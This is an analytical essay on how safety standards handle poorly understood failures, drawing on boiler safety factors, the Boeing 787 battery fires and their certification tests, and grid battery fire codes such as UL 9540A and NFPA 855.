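A boiler shell with a radius of 36 inches, a wall half an inch thick, a joint efficiency of 0.8 and steel with a strength of 55,000 psi should burst at about 611 psi. The first boiler code used a safety factor of 5, which allows a working pressure of about 122 psi.

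| Safety factor | Period | Allowed pressure for this shell | Strength the wall can lose before it bursts at that pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First boiler code | 122 psi | 80% |
| 4 | From the 1950s | 153 psi | 75% |
| 3.5 | From 1999 | 175 psi | 71% |

A margin is useful even when a committee does not understand a failure. Poor steel, thinning by rust and local stresses that the formula ignores all use up some of a boiler's spare strength, and the committee does not need to know which of them is present. But the margin protects only against causes whose effect is limited. A lap-seam crack keeps growing, so extra thickness only delays the explosion. When the water runs low, the exposed metal overheats and can lose most of its strength, so a thicker wall helps little.

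Engineers lowered the factor as they learned more. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) set out the case for moving from 4 to 3.5 in the main rules for pressure vessels. It drew on burst tests, failure data, and improvements since the 1950s in materials, welding and examination. The committee for power boilers used the same work to support the same change in its own rules.

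Better calculation had helped too. The engineer J. W. Jones (1989) told boiler inspectors in a talk that finite-element analysis came into practical use in the early 1960s. The method computes the stress in a structure by dividing it into many small pieces. By 2021 the code had rules for particular failure modes, and *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) discussed brittle fracture, fatigue and stress corrosion separately. Once engineers could check for fatigue directly, they no longer needed as much spare strength to cover it.

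Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to want the change, since lowering the factor from 4 to 3.5 makes a wall 12.5 per cent thinner and saves steel. The Welding Research Council's review included a comparison with foreign codes. The Council's second report considered factors from 3.0 down to 1.8 for vessels built under the stricter alternative rules, each with changes to design and construction requirements. Since 2017 those rules have used 3.0 for one class of vessel and 2.4 for another, according to an abstract by Nathan Barkley in ScienceGate's *design margin* listing.

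### The argument for prescription under ignorance

The boiler code suggests a general argument for fixing the design when nobody understands the failures:

1. The committee cannot write an adequate test, because it does not know which failure modes to test for.
2. Some existing designs have long service records with few failures.
3. Such a record is evidence against every failure mode that the design has been exposed to, including those nobody has named.
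4. A new unit that matches the old ones in all the features that matter, and works under the same conditions, will fail about as rarely.
5. Inspectors can check whether a unit matches.

So if manufacturers have to copy the proven designs, the risk should stay close to its known level.

The workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarised gives some support to the first premise and the conclusion. Participants pointed out that regulators have to predict performance when the concern is a rare catastrophe, usually from models that cannot cover every scenario. They suggested design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well, but acknowledged that there was little evidence comparing how well the two kinds of standard perform.

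The main objection is to the fourth premise. A committee that does not know why a technology fails, as with battery cells that short-circuit for unknown reasons, cannot tell which features a new unit must share with the old ones. It must either fix nearly every feature, which blocks harmless improvements, or guess which ones matter, in which case a manufacturer can comply fully and still change the one feature that kept the old design safe. This mattered for boilers because they were changing quickly, and a rule learned from boilers at 30 psi would have been of little use for larger, more complex ones at 80 psi.

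Slow failures also weaken the third premise. A lap-seam crack can take decades to develop, so ten years of service without a failure would have been poor evidence that the joint was safe. A rule that makes everybody copy the joint spreads a systematic failure through the whole industry. For a really new product, the second premise is false because there is no design with a long record to copy.

Prescriptive rules can also hide how little a committee knows. One view at the workshop was that such a rule can be "a fig leaf hiding underlying uncertainties", because the committee may never have worked out how much safety the rule provides. A precise figure in a standard looks like the result of a calculation even when it began as a compromise.

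### Leaving an exit

Defenders of prescription can reply that a rule need not bind a manufacturer who has good evidence for a different design. Coglianese and colleagues describe equivalency clauses, which let a firm depart from a required design if it can show comparable performance. Massachusetts has a simple version for boilers. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Effective date of changes in rules affecting construction of boilers*, anyone who wants to make a special type that the rules do not cover submits drawings and specifications to the state board, which can permit it. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* shows that by June 1915, within months of issuing its first code, the society had a procedure for "cases", which are rulings on materials and methods outside the existing rules.

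Building regulators have reached a similar arrangement from the opposite starting point. Bukowski explained that performance-based building codes usually keep prescriptive designs as "deemed to comply" solutions, while special bodies assess innovative materials. The prescriptive designs suit small firms, some of which would rather follow instructions than pay to develop their own designs.

Allowing exceptions to a prescribed design answers the complaint that prescription blocks better designs. It does much less to address ignorance of how the technology fails, because somebody still has to judge whether the new design is as safe as the old one. That is difficult if nobody has measured how safe the old one is, and the applicant's tests may miss the same unknown failure modes that led the committee to fix the design. Boiler engineers could at least burst a vessel and compare the result with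 the formula. They could also turn an exception into a rule. The factor of 3.5, for example, first appeared in two of ASME's cases and entered the main text for pressure vessels only in July 1999.

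## Requirements that fix the result: aircraft lithium batteries

Bursting a boiler shell under pressure is an informative test because steam pressure is also what bursts boilers in service. Once engineers have such a test, a committee can require the shell to hold a given pressure instead of specifying the thickness of the plate. A rule like this, which sets a result and a test for it but leaves the design to the manufacturer, is called a performance requirement. Performance requirements seem well suited to new technologies because the committee doesn't have to decide how the product should be built.

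The approach depends on two assumptions, the first being that somebody can measure the result. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, gives an example from US meat plants. The government set enforceable limits on Salmonella, which scientists had studied well enough to support a limit for each type of food. No comparable studies of E. coli existed, so the limits for that bacterium were only a guide.

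The other assumption is that the test triggers the failure that matters, at least as severely as real use would. A committee that does not understand a failure mode cannot check this, and a product may pass every test and still fail in a way that none of them triggers, as the Boeing 787's lithium batteries did.

### The 787's special conditions

The 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. Each battery has eight cells in a metal case. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made the batteries for Thales, a French contractor that Boeing hired to design this part of the electrical system. The main danger is thermal runaway, a self-feeding rise in temperature inside a cell that can spread to neighbouring cells. A cell in runaway usually vents, releasing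 hot gas and flammable liquid.

Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA decided that its battery rules did not cover them adequately, and in September 2007 it issued nine special conditions, which are one-off rules for a novel feature. The Japan Transport Safety Board pointed out in *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) that these were identical to the FAA's conditions for the emergency-light batteries on the Airbus A380, although the two batteries differed in layout and capacity.

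Under condition 2, the design of the batteries "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The condition fixed a result and left the design to Boeing, but it specified no test. Boeing proposed its own tests and analyses, and the FAA approved them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, summarises testimony from the board's April 2013 hearing. Boeing and FAA representatives had taken condition 2 to cover only venting with smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

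The NTSB's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), shows how this belief entered the safety assessment. Boeing listed several causes of venting, including internal short circuits, outside heat and charging in the cold, but concluded that only overcharging would lead to fire. It classed a battery fire as catastrophic, so the usual limit of one in a billion per flight hour applied, compared with one in 10 million for venting without fire. Boeing then concentrated on preventing overcharging.

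### The nail test

Boeing based its view of internal short circuits largely on one test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. GS Yuasa's engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit it from the inside. The cell vented smoke and the cells beside it grew hotter, but those cells did not vent. Boeing concluded that thermal runaway in one cell would not spread, and the certification plan the FAA approved in January 2007 included no internal short-circuit test.

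The battery tested on the bench was a preproduction unit with a different arrangement of vents from the battery that later flew. Its case had no ground wire, whereas on the 787 a wire connects the case to the aircraft's electrical return. The engineers tested it at roughly the temperature of the equipment bay in flight, 10 to 15 °C, although its operating limit was 70 °C.

One trial is also very little evidence. If runaway in one cell spreads to others with some fixed probability, a single trial without spreading rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only probabilities above 95 per cent. If cells vent once in 10 million hours, Boeing's target of less than one fire in a billion hours means that no more than one venting in 100 may become a fire. To show this with the same confidence by trial alone, GS Yuasa would have had to puncture about 300 batteries without the runaway spreading. Engineers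 normally avoid so many tests by relying on their understanding of the physics, but here they did not know whether the ground wire mattered. The three companies told the NTSB that there had been other nail tests of whole batteries, but the NTSB had no records of them to review.

Batteries had failed during development too. In November 2006 one caught fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger, and in July 2009 a cell vented at a laboratory that was testing the whole electrical system. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times, followed by overcharging in the first case and caused by repeated over-discharge and fast recharging in the second. The redesigns added protection against faulty charging, which fitted what Boeing already believed, but they did not establish what a short circuit could do by itself.

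By 2000, researchers outside aviation, supporting US Department of Energy work on car batteries, had found that an internal short circuit could send a cell into thermal runaway, and that the runaway could spread to other cells. In several designs it led to venting with smoke and fire. The FAA could have learned this without new research by consulting such experts, and the NTSB thought that doing so might have led it to recognise the need for an internal short-circuit test.

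### January 2013

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A mechanic found flames at the connector of the auxiliary power unit's battery. Thermal runaway had spread from one of the battery's cells to the other seven. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when its main battery failed. The crew landed at Takamatsu, where four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. The FAA and other regulators then grounded the 787.

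The NTSB traced the Boston failure to an internal short circuit in one cell and ruled out overcharging. The JTSB thought an internal short circuit was probably the cause at Takamatsu as well. Neither agency could establish what had started the short circuits. The JTSB suspected deposits of lithium metal from charging in the cold, perhaps combined with electrical disturbances, but could not exclude a stray metal particle or a damaged separator, the thin film between a cell's electrodes.

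Boeing had to fix the 787's battery although nobody could fully explain why it had failed. It added insulation between the cells, reduced the charging voltage, and put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure works whatever starts the thermal runaway, and some fire tests for grid batteries are based on the same idea. In January 2014, one cell vented on a 787 parked at Narita. The other seven cells did not vent, and the gas left through the duct.

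### How far off the prediction was

GS Yuasa estimated the rate of venting from about 14,000 of its industrial cells, none of which it knew to have failed. It used 60 per cent confidence, which gives an upper bound of about 0.92/T after T failure-free hours, compared with 3/T at 95 per cent confidence. Boeing arrived at a rate of one venting in 10 million flight hours.

By the time of the Narita event, three cell failures had occurred in under 250,000 flight hours, according to the JTSB. The predicted rate was one per 10 million flight hours, which gives an expected 0.025 failures over that period. The actual rate was about 120 times the predicted one. If such failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of three or more at the predicted rate is about 0.025³ ÷ 6, or 3 in a million.

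The third event could be left out because it involved the modified battery. The first two happened within 52,000 flight hours, and the chance of at least two in that time was still only about 1 in 70,000.

The JTSB criticised the choice of 60 per cent confidence, but that choice was a minor part of the error. Using 95 per cent would have raised the estimate only about threefold, and the chance of three events would still have been less than 1 in 10,000. The larger mistake was to assume that aircraft cells fail as rarely as similar cells in industrial equipment. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two were used. Aircraft batteries, for example, go through changes of altitude that industrial ones do not. GS Yuasa knew that the chemistry differed slightly, but held that the difference could change the effects of a failure and not its likelihood. In its recommendations to the FAA,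 the JTSB (2014) called the calculation "probably inappropriate".

### Why the later tests disagreed

Both safety boards arranged new nail tests on 787 batteries. The results varied with the ground wire and the temperature.

| Test | Ground wire | Starting temperature | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10 to 15 °C | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
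| JTSB | No | 30 °C | No |
| NTSB | Yes | 11 to 14 °C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70 °C | Yes |

At 70 °C the runaway spread with or without the wire, but at 30 °C it spread only with the wire. The JTSB explained that the punctured cell could swell until it touched a metal bar connected to the case, and a current of 1,000 amps or more could then flow through the wire to ground. The contact would break and re-form, and the arcing would heat the neighbouring cells. The JTSB therefore attributed the reassuring 2006 result to the missing wire.

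The NTSB's grounded battery also arced, but its other cells did not vent. The low starting temperature may explain this, although one trial of each arrangement is not enough to tell. However, the NTSB judged that the runaway at Boston spread at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, which is about as low as the test's starting temperature. The NTSB's test rig lacked some of the aircraft's electrical connections. Neither its two tests nor the 2006 test fully reproduced the damage to the Boston battery.

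The test result also depends on how the runaway is started. In March 2014 Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company working for the NTSB, simulated short circuits in single cells by pressing in an indenter, driving in a nail or heating one side with a hot pad. In preliminary results, the peak temperature at the same point on the cell ranged from about 240 to 375 °C, and the hot pad produced the highest temperatures. A battery that contains the heat from one method may therefore fail with another. Testers cannot simply choose the most realistic method, because real short circuits develop unseen inside a sealed cell. The NTSB quoted a 2012 report for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which found that no single test had gained general acceptance.

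How to measure a safe temperature was also disputed. Boeing had set the battery's limit at 70 °C, the level used for nickel-cadmium batteries, an older type. The NTSB concluded that this was too high, because its tests indicated that the cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C. In comments attached to the NTSB report, the French accident investigation bureau objected that the heating at 62 °C was below the instrument's sensitivity, and put the first reliable sign of self-heating at 85 °C.

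### From DO-311 to ARP7131

RTCA's first lithium battery committee was working during the same years. Its standard, DO-311, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Rechargeable Lithium Battery Systems* (2008), came out four months after the 787's special conditions took effect. Thales, Boeing and GS Yuasa sat on the committee, and members had also advised on the special conditions.

DO-311 included a destructive test in which engineers disabled the battery's protections and overcharged it. It had no specific procedure for simulating an internal short circuit, and the JTSB doubted that applying the standard to the 787 would have ensured a proper test of one. The NTSB said the standard did not cover everything about how a battery is installed in an aircraft. The emphasis on overcharging matches what Boeing and the FAA believed at the time, which probably shaped the standard. Agreement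 among Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa would have added little evidence, because all three relied on the same nail test.

In August 2014 the FAA told the NTSB that it was working with RTCA on a revision that would address the need to test a battery with one cell in thermal runaway from an internal short circuit. RTCA released DO-311A on 19 December 2017, almost five years after the Boston fire. According to an FAA presentation, *Lithium Battery Systems for Aerospace Applications* (Pereira, 2023), the committee that wrote it had 40 to 60 active members, including the aviation authorities of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. The FAA adopted DO-311A in March 2018 as its minimum standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. Its thermal runaway test uses a whole battery with the protections disabled, so a manufacturer cannot pass by arguing that the charger would have prevented the failure.

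Electric aircraft need much larger batteries for propulsion. For small aeroplanes and helicopters, SAE International's *Verification Process for Thermal Runaway Mitigation* (2024), or ARP7131, offers an alternative to the whole-battery test in DO-311A. Engineers first determine the worst credible runaway for a particular design, measured by the energy released and the highest temperature, and may use different methods to start it. They also identify two critical temperatures for the cell. At the lower one, a protective layer on the negative electrode reacts with the electrolyte, and the cell begins to produce its own heat. The higher one comes after the separator melts, when the electrodes touch and the cell heats rapidly to about 377 °C.

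This is a sensible response to the variation between trigger methods, since it makes engineers look for the worst case instead of accepting whatever one method produces. But someone still has to decide which cases are credible. In 2007 Boeing and the FAA did not consider a fire from an internal short circuit credible, and the same judgement under ARP7131 would lead to the same mistake. The method improves on the old one mainly when engineers already know the kind of failure and need to find out how severe it can be.

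### Nine years for a cargo test

Lithium batteries also travel as freight. Since April 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has banned them as cargo on passenger aircraft. On cargo aircraft, it has limited lithium-ion batteries to 30 per cent charge unless national authorities approve more. ICAO meant the passenger ban to last only until better controls existed. In late 2015 it had called for a performance standard for packaging, and SAE formed a committee, G-27, to write it.

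*Status of SAE G-27 Lithium Battery Packaging Performance Committee* (Ferguson, Chanson and Bucciere, 2018) describes the draft test. The tester heats one cell in a package by 5 to 20 °C a minute until it goes into thermal runaway. The package sits in a box with a spark source, which ignites any vapour that reaches a flammable concentration. To pass, the package must not release dangerous flame, fragments or vapour, and its surface must stay cool enough not to ignite neighbouring packages. If the cell does not go into runaway, the tester holds it at 200 °C for an hour and watches it for five more.

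The committee expected its first ballot early in 2019, but members did not approve the text until June 2024. SAE International's *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* (AS6413, 2024) came out that October, nearly nine years after ICAO's request.

The 2018 presentation lists problems that help explain the delay. The committee had about 280 members, about 50 of them with votes, and had to work through every disapproval. It was trying to cover both lithium-metal and lithium-ion products, and both single cells and complete batteries, which may need different ways of starting a runaway. Members also disagreed about whether a package should have to withstand a fire that starts outside it, and some wanted several laboratories to validate the method first. By September 2024, the committee had shrunk to about 200 people, 40 of them with votes (Ferguson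 and Johnson, 2024, *SAE G27 Committee Update*).

The final standard covers much less than the 2018 draft. It applies only to cylindrical lithium-ion cells up to the 21700 size, which is 21 mm across and 70 mm long. It does not cover flat or pouch-shaped cells, complete batteries, or external fires. The narrower scope let the committee publish a test for the cells it could handle. The ICAO ban let the committee take its time without exposing passengers to the risk, although shippers bore the cost.

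The test's validity remains in doubt even for those cells. In *Implementation of the SAE Performance-Based Packaging Standard for Lithium Batteries*, written for ICAO's dangerous goods panel, Pfund (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown that different laboratories would get the same result. The permitted range of heating rates could make results inconsistent. The standard requires testers to charge the cells 10 per cent above the level at which they will travel. Pfund warned that a small increase in charge can turn a mild failure into a violent one, and nobody had verified that the margin was large enough.

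Pfund's most important objection is that the standard is unclear about how to judge cells that do not go into runaway when heated. Such a cell might still fail violently if overcharged or crushed. A manufacturer could design cells to resist outside heat, and so do well in the test, without removing the other dangers. Pfund still thought the standard was better than having no common test, and proposed it as guidance for national authorities that approve shipments.

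SAE International's companion report, *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium Batteries as Cargo on Aircraft Background Information* (2024), gives the reasons for the heating rate, test chamber size and pass criteria. SAE plans to update the report together with the standard. When cells change, a later committee can check whether those reasons still hold, which is much harder when a standard contains only the numbers.

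### Leaky buildings and the case for performance rules

A performance requirement can also fail when the hazard is familiar, if nobody checks the result properly. New Zealand replaced prescriptive building rules with performance rules in its Building Act of 1991. Builders could use new materials if the building met broad objectives. Owners could hire private certifiers, and local authorities had to accept their certificates. The Act did not require inspections during construction.

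From the mid-1990s, houses and apartment blocks with certain synthetic claddings leaked. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes. Official inquiries found that the rules on outside moisture lacked detail, that there was no adequate system for certifying claddings, and that many private certifiers had little training. Local authorities and certifiers could not judge how the new claddings would perform. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the work, so approval standards fell.

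Defenders of performance rules have good replies. Both main inquiries into the leaky buildings supported keeping the performance approach, and one credited the Act with allowing cheaper and more innovative building. May pointed out that similar claddings had leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, and blamed the way New Zealand ran its system more than the type of rule. A similar defence applies to the 787. Condition 2 correctly forbade what happened at Boston, but the evidence chosen to show compliance was inadequate. No airliner battery of this kind had a long service record on which to base a prescriptive rule. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing review concluded that the 787 "met its intended safety level", though it also recommended improvements to Boeing's processes and the FAA's oversight.

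These replies show that performance rules do not create the underlying ignorance, but the type of rule may still make a difference. May thought that the leaks would probably still have occurred under New Zealand's old prescriptive rules, but that somebody would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. In Vancouver, regulators suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated. Under a prescriptive code, somebody has to approve a new material as an exception, whereas a performance rule allows its use as soon as someone accepts the evidence for it. The safeguard is then the test and the people who judge it, and both are weakest when a technology is new.

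## Requirements that assume failure: grid battery fires

Boeing fitted a steel enclosure around the 787's battery to contain a fire whatever its cause. A committee can write the same idea into a standard as an assumed-failure requirement, which takes the failure as given and requires the manufacturer to contain its consequences. GS Yuasa's nail test, by contrast, was a performance test that triggered one chosen cause. In a full assumed-failure test, the battery is already burning, and the tester measures how the fire affects everything around it.

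How far a requirement assumes failure is partly a matter of degree, because testers still have to start the failure somehow. DO-311A, the aircraft standard, partly assumes failure by having testers disable a battery's protections before the test. US rules for grid batteries went much further in this direction between 2017 and 2026.

A grid battery stores electricity for a power company, usually in steel containers or cabinets called enclosures. Each enclosure holds racks of modules, and each module holds cells. NFPA 855, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), covers how to install these batteries, and UL 9540A, from the testing organisation UL, describes fire tests for them.

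### The original test sequence

UL published the first edition of UL 9540A in November 2017. The first five editions had four levels:

1. Cell: testers force a cell into thermal runaway and measure the gas it gives off.
2. Module: they find out how many cells must go into runaway before a neighbouring cell follows.
3. Unit: they repeat that spreading failure in a complete unit, typically a rack, to see whether it passes from module to module.
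4. Installation: they test a larger arrangement, but only if the unit-level results call for it.

The American Clean Power Association's *ESS Codes and Standards Overview* (2023) lists the results that let a manufacturer of large outdoor batteries stop testing at the unit level. Flames must not reach past the planned gap between the unit and other objects, modules in neighbouring units must stay too cool to vent, there must be no explosion hazard, and escape routes must not become too hot.

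This method is more demanding than the nail test because testers keep adding failed cells until thermal runaway spreads. But it rests on the premise that trouble starts with a failure inside one cell, as the American Clean Power Association's *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) points out. That premise doesn't cover a leak that short-circuits many cells at once.

Manufacturers designed products to pass at the unit level, so they did not need the installation test. Schraiber and Schwalb, in *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing*, a guide from UL's commercial testing arm, credit this with sturdier designs that limited the spread of thermal runaway. The drawback, according to Anthrathodiyil (2026) in *NFPA 855*, was that many systems were never tested whole, and engineers had to calculate how a large fire would behave.

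### The explosion at McMicken

At about 17:00 on 19 April 2019, people reported smoke from a battery building at the utility APS's McMicken site in Surprise, Arizona. Firefighters arrived at 17:48. At 20:04, shortly after they opened the door, the gas inside exploded. DeCrane (2023), of the firefighters' union, reports that the blast seriously injured four members of a hazardous-materials team. Four other firefighters spent the night under observation for suspected exposure to hydrogen cyanide.

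The battery stored about 2 megawatt-hours and entered service in March 2017, eight months before UL published the first edition of its UL 9540A test method. UL found no report that anyone had tested the battery by that method.

APS's *Equipment failure at McMicken Battery Facility* explains that the utility commissioned several forensic studies and chose the consultancy DNV GL to combine them. DNV GL's report of July 2020 traced the fire to a failure inside one cell, which it attributed to deposits of lithium metal. LG Chem, which had made the cells, rejected that finding, citing tests by the engineering firm Exponent. It argued that the deposits did not conduct electricity, so they could not have caused a short circuit, and that instruments had recorded insulation faults before any cell lost voltage. It also said that when Exponent forced a pair of cells into runaway, the voltage trace did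 not match the one from the incident. LG Chem thought the more likely cause was heat from outside the cells, probably from electrical arcing in the rack.

LG Chem would have been responsible for a cell defect, so it had an interest in this conclusion, and APS had hired DNV GL. LG Chem conceded that nobody had established the root cause to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty.

The two sides agreed on what happened next. LG Chem accepted that flammable gas built up because the building had no way to vent it, and that Novec 1230, the fire suppressant installed there, could not stop runaway from spreading between modules. It blamed the injuries on poor system design and a lack of safety planning. A committee could act on each of those points without settling whether the fault had begun inside a cell.

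Stopping the fire from spreading between racks would not have been enough, however. NERC's *Battery Energy Storage System Cascading Thermal Runaway* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reports that thermal runaway severely damaged every module in one rack but left nearby racks mostly intact. That outcome could have passed a test that checked only whether fire crossed from rack to rack.

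NERC also reported that the contributing factors were not well known when the battery entered service. LG Chem disputed this, at least for the flammable gas. Researchers had shown by 2005 that cells in thermal runaway give off such gas, and nearly 100 people discussed the danger at a workshop in New York in November 2015. Both accounts may be right, since what specialists know does not always reach the people who design a given building. In *Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion*, a report for UL's fire safety institute, McKinnon (2020) recommended gas monitors that crews can read from a distance, protection against explosions, and full-scale tests.

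### Where the known causes lay

EPRI (2024), a US energy research institute, worked with the software company TWAICE and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to classify the fires and other failures in its public database of grid and commercial batteries. The database held 81 incidents, but only 26 had enough information to assign a cause. EPRI attributed three of these directly to the cells or modules, and the rest to the controls or to supporting equipment such as wiring, cooling and enclosures.

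Faulty integration, assembly and construction was the most common root cause. In 2021, a coolant leak during commissioning at the Victoria Big Battery in Australia started a fire that spread across two units. In September 2022, rainwater entered the Elkhorn battery in Moss Landing, California, through a gap left by a badly installed vent shield and caused arcing, which led to thermal runaway. Insulation alarms had gone off two days earlier but never properly reached the operator.

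This is good evidence that dangerous faults often begin outside the cells, but the 11 per cent figure is uncertain. Fires destroy evidence of manufacturing defects. EPRI also classified seven South Korean fires of 2018–2019 as control failures, because the operators had charged the batteries beyond recommended limits, but it acknowledged that cell defects might have contributed. If cells caused all seven, their share would rise to 10 of 26, or 38 per cent. If all 55 unclassified incidents had also begun in cells, the share would be 65 of 81, or 80 per cent. Manufacturers are often reluctant to disclose causes, and no US federal, state or local authority required them to report incidents.

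A committee cannot reliably rank the causes of battery fires from this record, but it can conclude that a test built around one failing cell leaves out some causes of past fires. According to the American Clean Power Association, fires in products with good UL 9540A results were the main reason for introducing a large-scale fire test.

### Three editions of NFPA 855

NFPA began work on NFPA 855 in 2016, after a request on behalf of the California Energy Storage Alliance, and issued the first edition, dated 2020, in August 2019. Installers had to divide batteries into groups of no more than 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and leave three feet between groups and between each group and the walls. In certain buildings, and outdoors near other property, a lithium-ion installation could store no more than 600 kWh. Remote outdoor sites were exempt from both limits (O'Connor, 2024).

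Local fire officials could relax these limits if a manufacturer supplied test evidence, mainly from UL 9540A. A battery the size of McMicken's would have to be split into 44 groups under the spacing rule, and its capacity is more than three times the 600 kWh maximum. The practical way to install a product of that size near other buildings was therefore to test it and ask for an exception. The 2023 edition kept the limits and the exceptions, as shown in *Ordinance No. 702*, which adopted it as local law in Hatfield Township, Pennsylvania. NFPA also added or revised requirements for gas detection, ventilation and explosion control in response to fires around the world.

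| | 2020 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire test | UL 9540A, which NFPA called "large-scale fire testing" | UL 9540A, which NFPA now called "fire and explosion testing" | UL 9540A and a large-scale fire with deliberately ignited gas |
| Formal hazard analysis | Mainly for batteries above the limits | Mainly for batteries above the limits | Expected for most installations |
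| Explosion protection | Venting or prevention | Venting or prevention | Prevention, with venting no longer enough by itself |

Venting lets an explosion happen and releases the pressure through panels that open. Prevention keeps the gas too thin to explode, usually with fans. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, released in September 2025, requires the average gas concentration to stay below a quarter of the lower flammable limit, the thinnest mixture with air that can burn. According to Risk Logic's *NFPA 855 (2026)* (2026), a gas detector that starts the fans must do so at no more than 10 per cent of the lower flammable limit. Exponent's *The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 contains numerous updates* (2026) describes an alternative for manufacturers that can support a different design with engineering analysis and tests of the installation.

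Prevention would have addressed the danger at McMicken more directly, because firefighters there opened a door onto gas that had not yet ignited. But a fan, unlike a panel that bursts open, needs power and a signal to start, so the 2026 edition treats prevention equipment as a critical safety system. Code Red Consultants' *Explosion Control and Prevention Updates in the 2026 Edition of NFPA 855* lists emergency power, commissioning and regular testing among the edition's requirements, along with a rule that gas must not pass between connected enclosures. Calculations must also allow for pockets where gas is more concentrated than average.

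### Burning the whole enclosure

The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 requires evidence that a fire in one unit will not spread to the next. Energy-Storage.news' *National Fire Protection Association releases NFPA 855 ESS safety standard, 2026 edition* (2025) describes tests in which engineers set fire to entire units and let them burn with all fire suppression switched off. The standard gives guidance on such a test but no detailed procedure. Until UL revised its method, manufacturers had to choose between a procedure from the standards body CSA Group and a draft from UL, according to TechConnect's *Large Scale Fire Testing*.

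UL Solutions dates the sixth edition of UL 9540A to 13 March 2026. Testers still run the cell and module tests, but they now go on to a large-scale fire test even when the results are good. Most non-residential products must pass that fire test. The separate unit test is now mainly for home batteries.

In the large-scale test, engineers start a fire in one enclosure with a propane burner or another ignition source. They ignite the vented gas and assume that any explosion has already opened the enclosure's vents and let in air. The fire must consume most of the cells, plastics and other fuel. Neighbouring enclosures stand at the manufacturer's recommended minimum spacing, with sensors to detect dangerous heating or thermal runaway. An engineer then assesses the results for the winds expected at each site. For indoor batteries, testers also check whether the building's sprinklers can control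 the fire.

The American Clean Power Association notes that the procedure is 30 pages long, compared with two for CSA's document, but requires mainly temperature data. Measurements of smoke, toxic gas and the peak rate of heat release are optional, as are the battery's own data during the fire and the times at which safety systems activate. The association says testers should also measure heat flux, the rate at which heat reaches nearby surfaces, although Schraiber and Schwalb mention heat-flux thresholds among the pass criteria. NFPA 855 requires information on toxic emissions, so a manufacturer can pass UL 9540A and still lack data that an installation needs.

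UL's sixth edition takes effect on 1 January 2027. The fifth and sixth editions will be in use together because manufacturers need time to redesign products and states take time to adopt NFPA 855. UL has proposed that each battery's label state which edition it met, because passing the unit test does not show that a product's neighbours would survive if the whole enclosure burned.

### Why containment needs less knowledge

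The case for assuming failure can be put in four steps:

1. Many different faults, such as a cell defect, a coolant leak, rainwater or overcharging, can end in a burning enclosure.
2. The effect of that fire on its neighbours depends mostly on the amount and type of fuel, the air supply, the wind and the distance, and much less on what started it.
3. Engineers can measure this effect by burning an enclosure.
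4. If the neighbours survive, the site is protected against the spread of fire from any fault that ignites one enclosure, including faults that nobody has thought of.

Suppose a site has 100 enclosures, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning in a given year. The site then has about a 1 per cent chance of a fire each year. Better containment does not lower that chance, but it limits the loss to one enclosure instead of, at worst, all 100. It gives the same protection if the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is badly wrong, as GS Yuasa's estimate for the 787 was.

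One burn is one trial, so recording only whether the neighbour caught fire would prove as little as the single nail test did. Temperature readings are more informative because they show how far a neighbouring cell stayed below the temperature at which it vents. Engineers can compare that margin with the extra heating from a stronger wind or a narrower gap. This is a good reason to make more of the optional measurements mandatory.

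The second step is the most open to challenge, because the cause of a failure sometimes affects its consequences. A fault that ignites its gas immediately produces a fire, while one that releases gas slowly into a closed container can produce an explosion. UL's large-scale test covers the fire, and NFPA's explosion rules cover the gas. The committees needed to know about both hazards, and McMicken had made the explosion hazard hard to ignore.

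### Where containment can fail

The test is based on a worst case of one burning enclosure, but a shared cause could ignite several. EPRI found that three of the four design-related failures in 2023 came from the same flaw, which let water into enclosures in New York and Idaho. If a storm exposes that flaw in every enclosure at a site, an undamaged enclosure may have fires on both sides.

The worst case also depends on which harms the committee counts. WECC's *Moss Landing BESS Fire Report* (2025), from the grid-reliability body for western North America, lists danger to first responders and possible environmental damage alongside the loss of equipment. Toxic smoke can reach a nearby town even if the next enclosure stays cool.

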